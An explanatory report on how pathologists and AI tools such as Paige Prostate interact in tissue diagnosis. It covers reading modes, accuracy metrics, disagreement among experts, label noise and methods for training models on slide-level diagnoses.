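# Human-in-the-loop AI in pathology: when expert labelling and review improve diagnostic accuracy

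## How a tissue diagnosis is made, and where AI and the pathologist meet

Pathology is the branch of medicine that diagnoses disease by examining tissue, cells and body fluids. Many hospitals now scan their microscope slides, and developers have trained AI models on such scans to find cancer, grade it and measure how much there is. A pathologist normally stays involved, an arrangement usually called "human in the loop". The term covers three different jobs: labelling the slides from which a model learns, reading slides with the model's help, and checking its output before a report goes out. An expert might add a lot in one job and very little in another, so each needs its own evidence.

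In the United States, "clinical pathology" means laboratory medicine, the analysis of blood, urine and other fluids. Elsewhere, the term often means diagnostic pathology in general. Most of the evidence on experts and AI concerns tissue, and a prostate biopsy illustrates every step of a tissue diagnosis.

### From the needle to the report

A urologist usually takes a prostate biopsy because a blood test showed a high level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) or a magnetic resonance scan looked suspicious. The European *EAU EANM ESTRO ESUR ISUP SIOG Guidelines on Prostate Cancer* recommend combining targeted samples with regional ones. Each pass of the needle brings out a core, a thread of tissue about a millimetre thick and a centimetre or two long.

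Laboratory staff fix the cores in formalin to stop decay, set them in paraffin wax and cut slices a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. They add two dyes to make the slices readable. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns most of the rest pink. A scanner then produces a whole-slide image, a high-resolution scan of the entire glass slide that the pathologist reads on a screen and that software can process.

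*An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (2026) includes a case that illustrates the next steps. It comes from Articulate Pro, a study in which eleven specialist pathologists at three English hospitals worked with Paige Prostate, a commercial cancer-detection program. One biopsy contained a tiny focus of doubtful glands. The pathologist leaned towards a benign diagnosis but was considering immunohistochemistry, an extra stain that uses antibodies to show whether cells carry a given protein. The software marked the focus as suspicious, and the tissue was then stained for two proteins, p63 and AMACR. Staining for p63 shows the outer layer of basal cells in benign prostate glands, which cancerous glands have lost. Cancerous glands also tend to carry AMACR. The final diagnosis was cancer of the lowest grade, and the patient went onto active surveillance, which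 means regular monitoring, with treatment only if the disease progresses.

Before the AI was introduced, pathologists at the three hospitals commonly ordered extra stains, in 39%, 26% and 40% of cases. At one hospital they asked a colleague for a further opinion in 8% of cases, while another had a routine second report on every case. Even then, some biopsies look suspicious but don't show enough for a diagnosis of cancer. Pathologists label these atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP).

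After diagnosing prostate cancer, the pathologist grades it. The system Donald Gleason devised in the 1960s grades the architecture of the glands from pattern 1 (close to normal) to pattern 5 (hardly any glands left), though almost only patterns 3 to 5 occur on today's biopsies. The sum of two patterns is the Gleason score, which maps onto five Grade Groups. *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025) describes the groups as follows.

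| Grade Group | Gleason score | Typical appearance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 or lower | Separate, well-formed glands |
| 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mostly well-formed glands, some poorly formed, fused or sieve-like (cribriform) |
| 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Pattern 4 predominates |
| 4 | 8 | A very mixed group: 4 + 4, 3 + 5 or 5 + 3 |
| 5 | 9 or 10 | Single cells, cords, solid sheets or dead centres, with or without pattern 4 |

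The first number in a Gleason score is the most common pattern. On a biopsy, the second is the highest remaining pattern, even if there is very little of it. So a biopsy with 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5 scores 3 + 5 = 8, Grade Group 4. A surgically removed prostate with the same proportions would score 3 + 4 = 7, Grade Group 2, and the pathologist would note the small high-grade component.

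Under a rule like this, a small area of tissue can strongly affect the grade. Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders describe a biopsy that is 96% pattern 3 and 4% tissue that falls between patterns 4 and 5. If the pathologist calls the 4% pattern 4, the man is in Grade Group 2 and may be eligible for surveillance. If the pathologist calls it pattern 5, he is in Grade Group 4 and needs active treatment. They say such cases are part of daily practice.

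Treatment depends on PSA and stage as well as grade. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) uses all three to sort patients into five risk groups. According to Prostate Cancer UK, NICE recommends active surveillance for the lowest-risk group and lists it as an option for the next group, alongside radiotherapy and surgery.

### What the model receives and what it returns

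A whole-slide image is too large for a neural network to process at once, so developers cut it into small squares called tiles. Paige Prostate works at half a micrometre per pixel. At that resolution, a core 12 millimetres long and 1 millimetre wide covers 48 million pixels, or about 950 tiles of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size. A slide often carries several slices of tissue and a case has many slides, so one patient can easily yield tens of thousands of tiles.

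The developers of Paige Prostate used multiple instance learning, which pairs each slide with its existing pathology report, so nobody had to outline the tumours. NICE's *Paige Prostate for prostate cancer* states that the archived cases came from one New York cancer centre between 2013 and 2017. A slide reported as cancer must have at least one tile containing cancer, and a slide reported as benign must have none. Training adjusts the model until its predictions for the tiles it rates most suspicious agree with the reports.

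The finished program's detection module labels each slide suspicious or not suspicious, and puts a crosshair on the most suspicious point of each suspicious slide. A second module proposes a Gleason score, estimates tumour length and the percentage of each pattern, and can fade out the benign tiles. Another product, Ibex Prostate Detect, issues alerts for slides and whole cases and adds a heat map, according to CAP Today's *FDA clears Ibex Prostate Detect* (2025). A yes-or-no label normally comes from a continuous score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which "not suspicious" becomes "suspicious".

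Paige Prostate's output omits some findings that belong in a pathology report. It has no category for atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP), and it classes cribriform glands as Gleason pattern 4 without identifying them as cribriform. The pathologist has to add that detail. International recommendations call for pathologists to report cribriform growth every time, because even one convincing cribriform gland is associated with a worse prognosis.

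A model's input can also depend on a pathologist's judgement. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), ArteraAI Prostate runs only after a pathologist has diagnosed cancer and chosen the slide with the highest Gleason score. The model will therefore analyse the wrong slide if the pathologist chooses incorrectly.

### Labeller, assisted reader, reviewer

Experts label the data before the model is trained. For Paige Prostate, the labels came from reports that pathologists wrote for patient care rather than to train software. For other systems, experts mark regions by hand, which takes far more time. In both cases the model learns to reproduce their judgement, and pathologists disagree with one another often enough for that to matter.

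The assisted reader diagnoses a current patient with AI output available, and the timing of that output matters a lot. In a second read, the pathologist commits to a diagnosis before seeing the output. In a concurrent read, the output is visible from the start. The FDA authorised Paige Prostate for second reads only, so the pathologist sees the coordinates of the suspicious point after an initial review. Articulate Pro used both types of read, one after the other. During the second-read phase, pathologists did all their normal work, including ordering stains and seeking further opinions, and locked a report before opening the AI results. If the report and the AI results differed on cancer versus benign, or on the highest Grade Group (counting groups 4 and 5 as the same), the pathologists resolved the difference with a stain or a colleague's opinion. During the concurrent phase, they could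 consult the output at any time.

A second read records the pathologist's unaided diagnosis, so the software's effect can be seen in each case. It is also slow, and one of the three hospitals gave up after only 11 cases because of the extra data entry and the requirement to settle disagreements. A concurrent read can save time and direct attention to a small focus, but it leaves no unaided diagnosis for comparison and increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output instead of checking for oneself.

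Even a locked first diagnosis may not be fully independent of the AI. The pathologist had seen the tiny focus and would have considered a stain anyway, but signed it off as benign knowing that the software was about to look too. It would be wrong, or at least too simple, to count that case as a cancer the human missed and the AI caught, and the study's discussion makes the same point.

The reviewer starts from the model's finding and decides whether to accept it. *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* describes one version, in which AI reads biopsies first and screens out benign ones so that pathologists can concentrate on the rest. A 2026 validation study, *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, supports further evaluation of its system as a screening aid under a pathologist's supervision but rules out autonomous use, citing false alarms,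 overgrading and errors from slide artefacts. In practice, reviewing and concurrent reading are hard to separate. A pathologist who looks hard at flagged slides and glances at the others is acting as a reviewer, even if the protocol calls for concurrent reading.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Researchers score a reader or a model against a reference standard, the answer they treat as correct, such as a panel's verdict or the result of a further test. In a hypothetical example, a model reads 1,000 biopsies, 400 of them with cancer, and performs about as well as one classifier covered in *Precision Diagnostics in Prostate Cancer* (2026). That classifier reached sensitivities of 97.1% to 100% and specificities of 87.5% to 97.6% at outside institutions.

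| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: suspicious | 388 | 60 | 448 |
| Model: not suspicious | 12 | 540 | 552 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the model flags, 388 of 400, or 97%. Specificity is the share of cancer-free biopsies that it does not flag, 540 of 600, or 90%. A pathologist looking at a flag wants a different measure, the positive predictive value, which is the chance that the flag is right. It is 388 of 448, or 87%. The negative predictive value, the chance that an unflagged biopsy is free of cancer, is 540 of 552, or 98%.

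Predictive values depend on how common cancer is. If the same model is given 1,000 biopsies of which only 100 contain cancer, it will produce 97 correct flags and 90 false ones, and its positive predictive value will drop to 52%.

The table also depends on the threshold. Lowering it catches more cancers but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign biopsy. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table supplies one point on the curve, and joining that point to the curve's two endpoints with straight lines gives an area of 0.935. Since two models with the same AUC can miss different numbers of cancers at the thresholds in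 use, FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a guidance document for radiology software, recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity as well.

An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. In the table, the odds of a flag are 388 to 12 for cancers and 60 to 540 for the rest, a ratio of 291. Hospital studies more often use odds ratios to compare two periods, where they are easy to misread. Suppose pathologists order extra stains for 400 of 1,000 biopsies without AI and for 250 of 1,000 with it. The odds fall from 400:600 to 250:750, an odds ratio of 0.5, but the number of biopsies with extra stains falls by only 37.5%.

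Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance. The model and the reference agree on 928 of the 1,000 biopsies. Two raters assigning diagnoses at random, with the same totals, would agree on about 510, so kappa is (0.928 − 0.510) / (1 − 0.510), or 0.85. Grading is harder than detection. At one Articulate Pro hospital, Paige Prostate and the unaided pathologist assigned the same Grade Group in 117 of 183 cancers, with a kappa of 0.51.

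These figures are hard to interpret without knowing whether they are measured per slide or per case. If a model wrongly flags 3% of benign slides and its errors are independent, about 31% of benign cases with twelve slides will have at least one false flag. Sensitivity, by contrast, is higher per case when cancer appears on several slides, because the model has several chances to detect it.

The reference standard also calls for caution, because Articulate Pro scored the software against the final signed report, whose author had access to the AI output. If a pathologist wrongly accepted a flag, that false positive would have been counted as a true positive. The study also counted ASAP as a positive diagnosis. Of the 17 cases counted as missed by the AI across the two main AI phases, 15 were ASAP, which the software was not trained to recognise as a separate category.

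### Reader studies and studies in patient care

In a reader study, pathologists judge a fixed set of cases with and without AI, outside patient care. The FDA prefers designs in which every reader reads every case. For concurrent reading, where pathologists see the AI output as they read, it describes a crossover design in which each pathologist reads the cases with and without AI in separate sessions and in randomised order. The FDA recommends a washout of at least four weeks between sessions to let memories of the cases fade. For second reads, pathologists can make an unaided diagnosis and then see the AI output in the same session.

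In a crossover study, the same pathologists read the same slides with and without the software, so a well-run study lets researchers attribute a change in accuracy to the software with some confidence. In the study behind Paige Prostate's US authorisation, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images, 171 with cancer and 356 benign, first without the software and then with it. The FDA reports that cancer detection improved by 7.3% on average, with no effect on the reading of benign slides. It also notes that the study did not evaluate patients' final diagnoses, which are typically based on several biopsies.

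Another weakness of reader studies is that organisers usually enrich the case set with disease or difficult cases, because a natural sample would contain too few. The FDA warns that enrichment probably changes how readers perform. A pathologist who expects cancer on every third slide reads differently from one at the end of a long list of mostly benign cases. The diagnoses made in the study also have no consequences for the patients or the pathologists.

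A study in routine patient care includes cases as they arrive and can record things a reader study cannot, such as how many stains pathologists order, how long a report takes and what treatment the patient is offered. Randomly assigning cases to AI or no AI gives the cleanest comparison, but a randomised trial for a rare disease may need an impractical number of patients. Articulate Pro compared a baseline period without AI with a later period of concurrent reading. The two periods had different patients, and anything else that changed between them could be mistaken for an effect of the software. At one hospital, only two of the four pathologists in the AI period had also reported in the baseline period, so any difference there is partly due to the change in pathologists.

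## What an expert's label is worth when experts disagree

Competent pathologists often give different answers for the same slide, so a study's results can change with the pathologists who take part. This causes problems for AI in both the labels on slides, regions or cells that a model learns from and the reference standard that researchers later use to score it, because both usually rest on pathologists' opinions. If the same pathologists supply both, a habit of theirs can enter the training data and go undetected in the test.

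### How far pathologists disagree

Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, had 115 pathologists from eight US states read 60 breast biopsies each, one slide per case, from a pool of 240. Three specialists had assigned each case a reference diagnosis of benign, atypia (abnormal growth that falls short of cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS, cancer cells still confined to the milk ducts) or invasive cancer. Of the 6,900 readings, 75.3% matched the specialists' diagnosis. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue and 84% for DCIS, but only 48% for atypia. On one atypia slide, 13 of 27 pathologists chose atypia, nine chose benign and five chose DCIS, a diagnosis that can lead to surgery or radiation.

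The readers had some sense of which readings they were likely to get wrong. They matched the specialists in 81% of the readings they rated as easier and 62% of those they rated as harder.

Agreement is worse for skin lesions. For *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (2017), Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues gave 187 pathologists slides of melanocytic lesions, growths of pigment cells that range from ordinary moles to melanoma. For one slide, 36 pathologists used 18 different diagnostic terms. Many such terms would lead to the same treatment, so the researchers sorted them into five classes by how much treatment each diagnosis requires. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without knowing they were the same.

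| Class | Examples | Readings that matched the panel | Same pathologist chose the same class again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Ordinary mole, mild atypia | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderate atypia | 25% | 35% |
| III | Severe atypia, melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

The third column groups lesions by the panel's class and the fourth by the pathologist's own first answer, so the two aren't directly comparable. Still, pathologists who first chose class II changed their own answer about two-thirds of the time on the second reading.

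Both studies make pathologists look less reliable than they are at work. The organisers included many difficult lesions, and the readers had a single slide, no extra stains and no colleague to consult. When Elmore and colleagues reweighted the skin results to match the mix of lesions in practice, where 83% are class I, they estimated that a panel would confirm 82.8% of diagnoses. But almost all of the improvement comes from the plainly benign moles, and a panel would confirm only 26% of class II diagnoses.

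Gleason grading has a similar problem. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* reports mostly fair to moderate agreement between pathologists. Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of 1,015 tissue microarray cores, small discs of tissue mounted together on one slide, in *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*. An international group of 54 pathologists helped to annotate the cores, with three pathologists marking the growth patterns in each. Kappa within these groups of three ranged from 0.23 to 1.00, and most discrepancies with the cores' existing scores were at the borders between patterns 3 and 4 and between 4 and 5.

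Even those figures probably overstate how much the pathologists agree. The annotators could see the existing Gleason score for each core, and although the organisers encouraged them to depart from it, seeing the same score tends to make people's answers more alike. A core is also much smaller than a biopsy, so the study didn't test how pathologists combine patterns across a whole case.

A grade label also depends on when the pathologist wrote it. According to *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment*, the International Society of Urological Pathology revised the grading criteria in 2005, 2014 and 2019. Paige Prostate's archived training cases date from before and after the 2014 revision. This matters little for a label of cancer or benign, but a developer who took Gleason scores from the same archive would be mixing scores assigned under two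 sets of criteria.

### What more readers add

The usual remedy for disagreement is to ask more people. If three readers each answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether a slide contains cancer, correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. That is the probability that all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) plus the probability that exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384). With five such readers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time. But if each reader is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is less accurate than a single reader, at 35.2%.

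However, pathologists' mistakes are related, because pathologists learned from similar textbooks and are looking at the same slide, which may be poorly cut or resemble something else. Suppose one slide in ten misleads everybody, and each reader is right 88.9% of the time on the other nine, which keeps the individual average at 80%. A panel of three is then right 86.9% of the time, a panel of five is right 89.0% of the time, and no panel can exceed 90%.

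A panel has trouble noticing errors that all its members share. In the breast study, the three specialists agreed independently on 180 of the 240 cases and settled the others by discussion. If all three had made the same mistake on a slide, no disagreement would have alerted them. Developers also use such panels to label training data. *Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* used a three-expert consensus on 240 breast slides, with 428 marked regions, as the labels for a model.

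Discussion catches some errors that a majority vote would miss. One of the invasive cases in the breast study was mostly DCIS, with a tiny focus of invasion that two of the three specialists missed at first. The panel confirmed the invasion at a consensus meeting, but a majority vote on their independent answers would have labelled the case DCIS. Such discussion is slow (the panel met for four full days), and a forceful member can sway the others.

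Some panels let one person decide when there is no majority. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, asked eight experienced pathologists to review 792 skin lesions from eight German hospitals, all removed on suspicion of melanoma. All eight agreed on 424 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 720 (90.9%). They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 melanomas that had not yet invaded. For the 72 lesions without a majority, the most experienced pathologist's diagnosis became the label.

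That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven. The diagnosis was invasive melanoma in 37 of the 72 tie-breaks, and these cases make up nearly a fifth of all the invasive melanomas in the dataset. The decisions may well be right, but the "panel" labels that a developer downloads for the hardest lesions reflect one person's threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma.

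A plain vote has the opposite weakness, since it gives the best and worst readers equal weight. The statisticians Dawid and Skene devised a way to estimate each annotator's reliability from the annotators' answers alone. The method starts with a rough guess at the true label of every item, such as the majority answer. It compares each annotator's answers with those guesses to estimate how often that person labels a true tumour cell as a tumour cell, how often as a lymphocyte (a type of immune cell), and so on. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible label, giving annotators more weight on the categories they handle well. The two steps repeat until the estimates stabilise.

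In symbols, the probability that an item truly belongs to class k is proportional to

p(k) × π₁(a₁ | k) × π₂(a₂ | k) × π₃(a₃ | k) …

where p(k) is how common the class is, a₁ is the first annotator's answer, and π₁(a₁ | k) is the probability that this annotator gives that answer when the truth is k.

Suppose cancer and benign are equally common, one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The good annotator says cancer and the others say benign. A majority vote would label the slide benign. Weighting each label by its annotator's accuracy gives cancer 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and benign 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the probability of cancer is 89%. Over many slides, the vote would be right 81.6% of the time. The weighted answer would be right 95% of the time, because with these numbers it always matches the good annotator's label.

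Amgad, Atteya and colleagues (2022), in *NuCLS*, used this method to merge labels for cell nuclei in breast cancer, and treated a failure to mark a nucleus as one of the possible answers. The method estimates reliability from agreement between annotators, without reference to the true classes, and assumes that annotators err independently once the true class is fixed. Two annotators who share a misconception will therefore make each other look reliable.

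Another option is to keep the disagreement in the label. If two of three pathologists call an area pattern 4 and the third calls it pattern 3, a soft label records two-thirds pattern 4 and one-third pattern 3, whereas a majority label records only pattern 4. Mittmann and colleagues trained their model on soft labels, and its predictions often reflected how far the annotators had agreed. Soft labels seem a more accurate training target for borderline glands, although a pathologist writing a report still has to choose a grade.

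### Stains, counts and outcomes

Votes, discussions and weightings all combine opinions about the same image. A different kind of test, where one exists, can add new evidence. For example, the p63 stain for basal cells is much firmer evidence than an impression of a prostate gland's shape. Amgad and colleagues suggest immunohistochemistry as a more objective reference for cell types that even pathologists struggle to tell apart in the standard pink and purple stain.

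Stains are also subject to error. *Concordance of immunohistochemistry for predictive and prognostic factors in breast cancer* compared biopsies with surgical specimens from the same 923 patients. Results matched in 97.8% of cases for the oestrogen receptor but in only 68% for HER2, a protein that helps to determine drug treatment. Some of the mismatch may come from variation within tumours and some from how the stain was read. Either way, a HER2 stain on a biopsy is an unreliable reference for the whole tumour. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* describes the diagnosis of melanoma under the microscope as still subjective despite immunohistochemistry.

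Molecular tests can also need interpretation. Fluorescence in situ hybridisation makes copies of a gene glow inside the nucleus, and laboratories use it to see whether a tumour has extra copies of the HER2 gene. *Automated detection of the HER2 gene amplification status* tested a program that classifies such nuclei. The 1,183 nuclei in the test had no unambiguous correct labels, so the paper reported the program's average agreement with three pathologists.

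When experts estimate a quantity, their estimates can be checked against a count. Frei, Oberson and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologist Computer-Aided Diagnostic Scoring of Tumor Cell Fraction*, asked 69 pathologists to estimate by eye the percentage of tumour cells in ten regions of colorectal cancer, where experts had counted the cells by hand. The unaided estimates varied around the counts with a standard deviation of 9.9 percentage points. Counting removes the guesswork from the proportion, but the experts still had to judge by eye whether each cell was a tumour cell.

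Agreement among experts is a poor substitute for patient outcomes, which might seem the best reference. In the breast study, Elmore and colleagues say there is no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predict clinical outcomes better than those of the 115 participants. *Pattern-Anchored Diagnosis of Oral Epithelial Dysplasia* makes the same point about precancerous changes in the mouth, where agreement on grading is low (pooled kappas of 0.22 to 0.31). Training can increase agreement among pathologists without making their grades better at predicting cancer.

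Patient outcomes take years to emerge, and treatment changes them. Once a surgeon has removed a suspicious mole, nobody can find out how it would have developed. Outcomes are a good reference for a model that predicts the course of a disease, but are much less useful for checking whether a slide contains cancer.

### When the reference is wrong

Researchers call mistakes in labels "label noise". Noise in a test set limits the accuracy a model can be shown to have. If the reference answers to a yes-or-no question are right 90% of the time, a perfect model would score 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to those in the reference, would score 86%. Over 1,000 cases it would be marked wrong on 140, including 95 where the model was right and the reference was wrong.

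In the German melanoma study, the panel's label differed from the hospital's diagnosis in 118 of the 792 lesions, or 14.9%. A model that reproduced the panel's labels perfectly would therefore score 85.1% against the hospital reports. In 11 of the 118, all eight experts had independently agreed on a diagnosis that contradicted the report, and the report was probably wrong in most of those.

The other 107 are less clear, since the panel could be wrong too. Haggenmüller and colleagues found that one hospital's reports differed from the panel's labels in only 5.7% of lesions, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the five other hospitals with enough cases to assess. That hospital routinely stains doubtful lesions and requires two pathologists for every melanoma diagnosis. It also often examines ambiguous lesions with a special microscope before surgery. Better labels are the most likely explanation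 for the lower rate, though an easier mix of lesions would also reduce disagreement.

A model can score above the ceiling by learning the reference's mistakes. Random mistakes in training labels do limited damage, because they push the model in no particular direction and the correct examples can outweigh them. Mistakes that mostly go in one direction are more serious. In the German data, the panel moved 53 lesions out of the invasive melanoma category and only 13 moles and non-invasive melanomas into it. By the panel's standard, the hospitals were diagnosing invasive melanoma too often. A model trained on their reports would probably do the same, and it would look accurate when tested against more reports from the same hospitals.

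An easy check is to score the readings again with a different reference. In 17 cases in the breast study, the specialists had not been unanimous and their final verdict differed from the participants' most common answer. Using the participants' answer for those cases, or dropping them, changed the results little. In the skin study, Elmore and colleagues tried three references: the expert panel, the most common answer among participants with specialist skin training, and the most common answer among all participants. More than 40% of readings in each of classes II, III and IV disagreed with the reference, whichever one they used. The disagreement is therefore hard to attribute to unusual judgments by the three panellists.

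### Which labels need a pathologist

Amgad and colleagues tested how much expertise labelling takes. They recruited 32 medical students and graduates and seven pathologists to label nuclei in breast cancers from 125 patients. In part of the project, several people labelled the same areas and nobody corrected their work, so the researchers could compare the students' merged labels with the pathologists'.

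The non-pathologists found nuclei about as well as the pathologists did, but had more trouble naming them. When every nucleus counted equally, so that common types dominated, the non-pathologists' merged labels reached an AUC of 0.93. When every cell type counted equally, the AUC fell to 0.75, because they were much less reliable on the uncommon types. Adding annotators helped up to about six per area but made little difference after that. Labelling cells of the supporting tissue took more annotators than labelling tumour cells or the immune cells around them.

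Visibility explains part of this. Of the immune cells, which are dark and tend to cluster, 53.3% were found by at least 16 of the non-pathologists, compared with only 21.4% of the fibroblasts, which are pale and scattered. Pathologists as well as students disagreed about which cells were lymphocytes and which were plasma cells, two kinds of immune cell that often sit together. Even on broader groups of cell types, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa, was 0.66 among pathologists and 0.60 among non-pathologists. So a student can label tumour cells, but a rare cell type calls for a pathologist, and a stain may be more useful than either for telling lymphocytes from plasma cells.

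All the non-pathologists in the experiment had some medical training, so it did not test members of the public, and its reference standard was only the pathologists' own opinion. It also tested only the labelling of single cells. Students who can recognise a tumour nucleus may be unable to distinguish atypia from DCIS, which depends on how cells are arranged and how far the change extends.

In the breast study, pathologists who read at least 20 breast cases a week matched the panel's diagnosis 80% of the time, against 72% for those who read fewer than five. Those who had specialist training or described themselves as experts matched it 79% of the time, against 74% for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance. *Pathologist characteristics associated with accuracy and reproducibility of melanocytic skin lesion interpretation* (2018) also links specialty training and experience to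 higher accuracy.

Disagreement is greater in second opinions on difficult cases. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, two specialists reviewed 121 melanocytic tumours that other pathologists had diagnosed, and disagreed with the first diagnosis in 68. The cases came from a referral centre, so the rate is a poor guide to disagreement about ordinary moles. Reading it as an error rate also assumes that the specialists were correct, which needs testing.

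### Labels that record doubt, and labels that AI has touched

Atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) is difficult to use in any reference standard because it records a pathologist's uncertainty rather than a disease. It means the pathologist found suspicious prostate glands but could not decide whether they were cancerous, and a colleague might have decided from the same slide. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* describes the category as lacking clear criteria and showing poor agreement. In Articulate Pro, ASAP's share of cases ranged from 2.9% to 9.2% across hospitals and phases.

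At one hospital the share was 6.0% without AI, 3.9% with concurrent reads and 9.2% with second reads. These differences may be due to chance. The study also suggests that in second reads pathologists may have overthought their first answers so that those answers wouldn't differ from the software's.

Most of the software's apparent misses were labelled ASAP, so its measured miss rate depends mostly on the decision to count ASAP as positive. A larger panel wouldn't resolve these cases, because it would only show how many pathologists were unsure. Further stains or a repeat biopsy could settle some of them. For the rest, researchers can report ASAP separately and give sensitivity for definite cancer alone.

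The AI also influenced the final reports that served as Articulate Pro's reference. The hypothetical model from the previous section illustrates the effect. It read 1,000 biopsies, raised 60 false alarms and missed 12 of 400 cancers. Suppose the pathologist wrongly accepts 15 of the false alarms, overlooks six of the missed cancers because the software didn't flag them, and gets everything else right. With the signed reports as the reference, sensitivity rises from 97% to 98.5% and specificity from 90% to 92.4%. The software hasn't improved, but 21 of its errors now count as correct because the pathologist made them too.

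Something similar can happen when software helps to make the labels. In most of the NuCLS project, students and pathologists saw an algorithm's suggestions as they labelled. Better suggestions raised the AUC of the students' merged labels from 0.92 to 0.95, but the pathologists who supplied the reference had also seen suggestions, so part of the gain may reflect both groups being influenced in the same direction. Amgad and colleagues could partly check this because the same people had first labelled the areas without suggestions. Kappa between a person's labels with and without suggestions averaged 0.87 for pathologists and 0.74 for non-pathologists. The pathologists' labels changed less, but the safest reference still comes from people who label the cases before they see any output.

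## How much expert labelling a model needs

Marking every patch of tumour on a slide takes a pathologist far longer than giving the slide a diagnosis, and hospital archives already hold diagnoses for thousands of slides. A developer therefore has to choose between a few slides marked in detail and many slides with only a diagnosis. Researchers call training on the diagnosis alone "weak supervision".

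Outlining the cancer on a 12-millimetre prostate core gives each of its about 950 tiles a label, whereas a diagnosis gives one label for the whole core. But those tiles come from one patient, one batch of stain and one scanner, and neighbouring tiles look much alike. A model trained on a few such cores therefore learns little about how cancer varies between patients or how slides vary between laboratories.

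### Learning from a diagnosis

Multiple instance learning, the method behind Paige Prostate, does not require pathologists to outline tumours on the slides. *Clinical-grade computational pathology using weakly supervised deep learning on whole slide images* (Campanella, Hanna and colleagues, 2019) describes its use at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York.

1. The network gives every tile on a slide a probability of cancer.
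2. A pooling rule turns the tile scores into one score for the slide. Under the simplest rule, maximum pooling, the slide takes the score of its most suspicious tile.
3. A loss function measures how far the slide's score is from the reported diagnosis.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce the loss, and the next round begins.

If p is the slide's score, and y is 1 for cancer and 0 for benign, the loss is

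−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

Suppose the most suspicious tile scores 0.6. If the reported diagnosis is cancer, the loss is 0.51 and the adjustment raises that tile's score. If the diagnosis is benign, the loss is 0.92 and the adjustment lowers it.

Early in training, the highest-scoring tile on a cancer slide may well show a fold in the tissue or a clump of harmless cells. But folds also occur on benign slides, where training pushes their scores down, so after enough slides the tiles that still score highly mostly show cancer. Anything else that regularly appears with cancer can also keep a high score, and a pathologist's pen marks are an obvious risk. Campanella and colleagues removed the few slides (fewer than ten) with excessive pen marks but kept those with air bubbles, folds and blurring.

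With maximum pooling, one wrongly flagged tile can cause a benign slide to be classified as cancer. If the network wrongly flags one benign tile in 1,000 and its errors are independent, 61% of benign cores with 950 tiles will have a false alarm. If it wrongly flags only one in 10,000, 9% still will. Campanella and colleagues therefore added a second network that analyzes the most suspicious tiles together. It raised the AUC for prostate cancer from 0.986 to 0.991 but made no significant difference for the other two tissues they studied.

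Attention pooling is another solution, which Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *Data-efficient and weakly supervised computational pathology on whole-slide images*, used to train on slide labels alone. A small extra network gives each tile a raw attention score, and a formula called softmax converts these into weights that add up to 1. Suppose three tiles have cancer scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and raw attention scores of 2, 0 and 0. The first tile's weight is e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 0.79, and the other two get about 0.11 each. The slide's score is then 0.74, compared with 0.9 under maximum pooling and 0.4 under a plain average. (Working systems usually average the tiles' features, and only then score the slide, but the weights do the same job.)

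Every tile now has some influence on the result, so a single stray tile distorts it less. Developers can also display the weights as a heat map. A high weight means that a tile influenced the slide's score, not necessarily that it contains cancer.

### Thousands of diagnoses against 270 marked slides

Campanella and colleagues collected 44,732 slides from 15,187 patients. They trained separate models to find prostate cancer, basal cell carcinoma (a common skin cancer), and breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes in the armpit. The AUCs were about 0.99, 0.99 and 0.97, respectively. When they trained the prostate model on sets of 100 to 8,000 slides, its error was still falling at the largest size, and they concluded that good performance generally takes at least 10,000 slides.

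CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph-node slides, includes 270 training slides on which experts had marked the metastases. The researchers also trained a fully supervised model on these slides, then tested it and their weakly supervised model on both sets of test slides.

| Training slides | AUC on test slides from the same collection | AUC on test slides from the other collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
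| 270 from CAMELYON16, tumours marked | 0.930 | 0.727 |
| About 6,900 from the hospital, diagnosis only | 0.965 | 0.899 |

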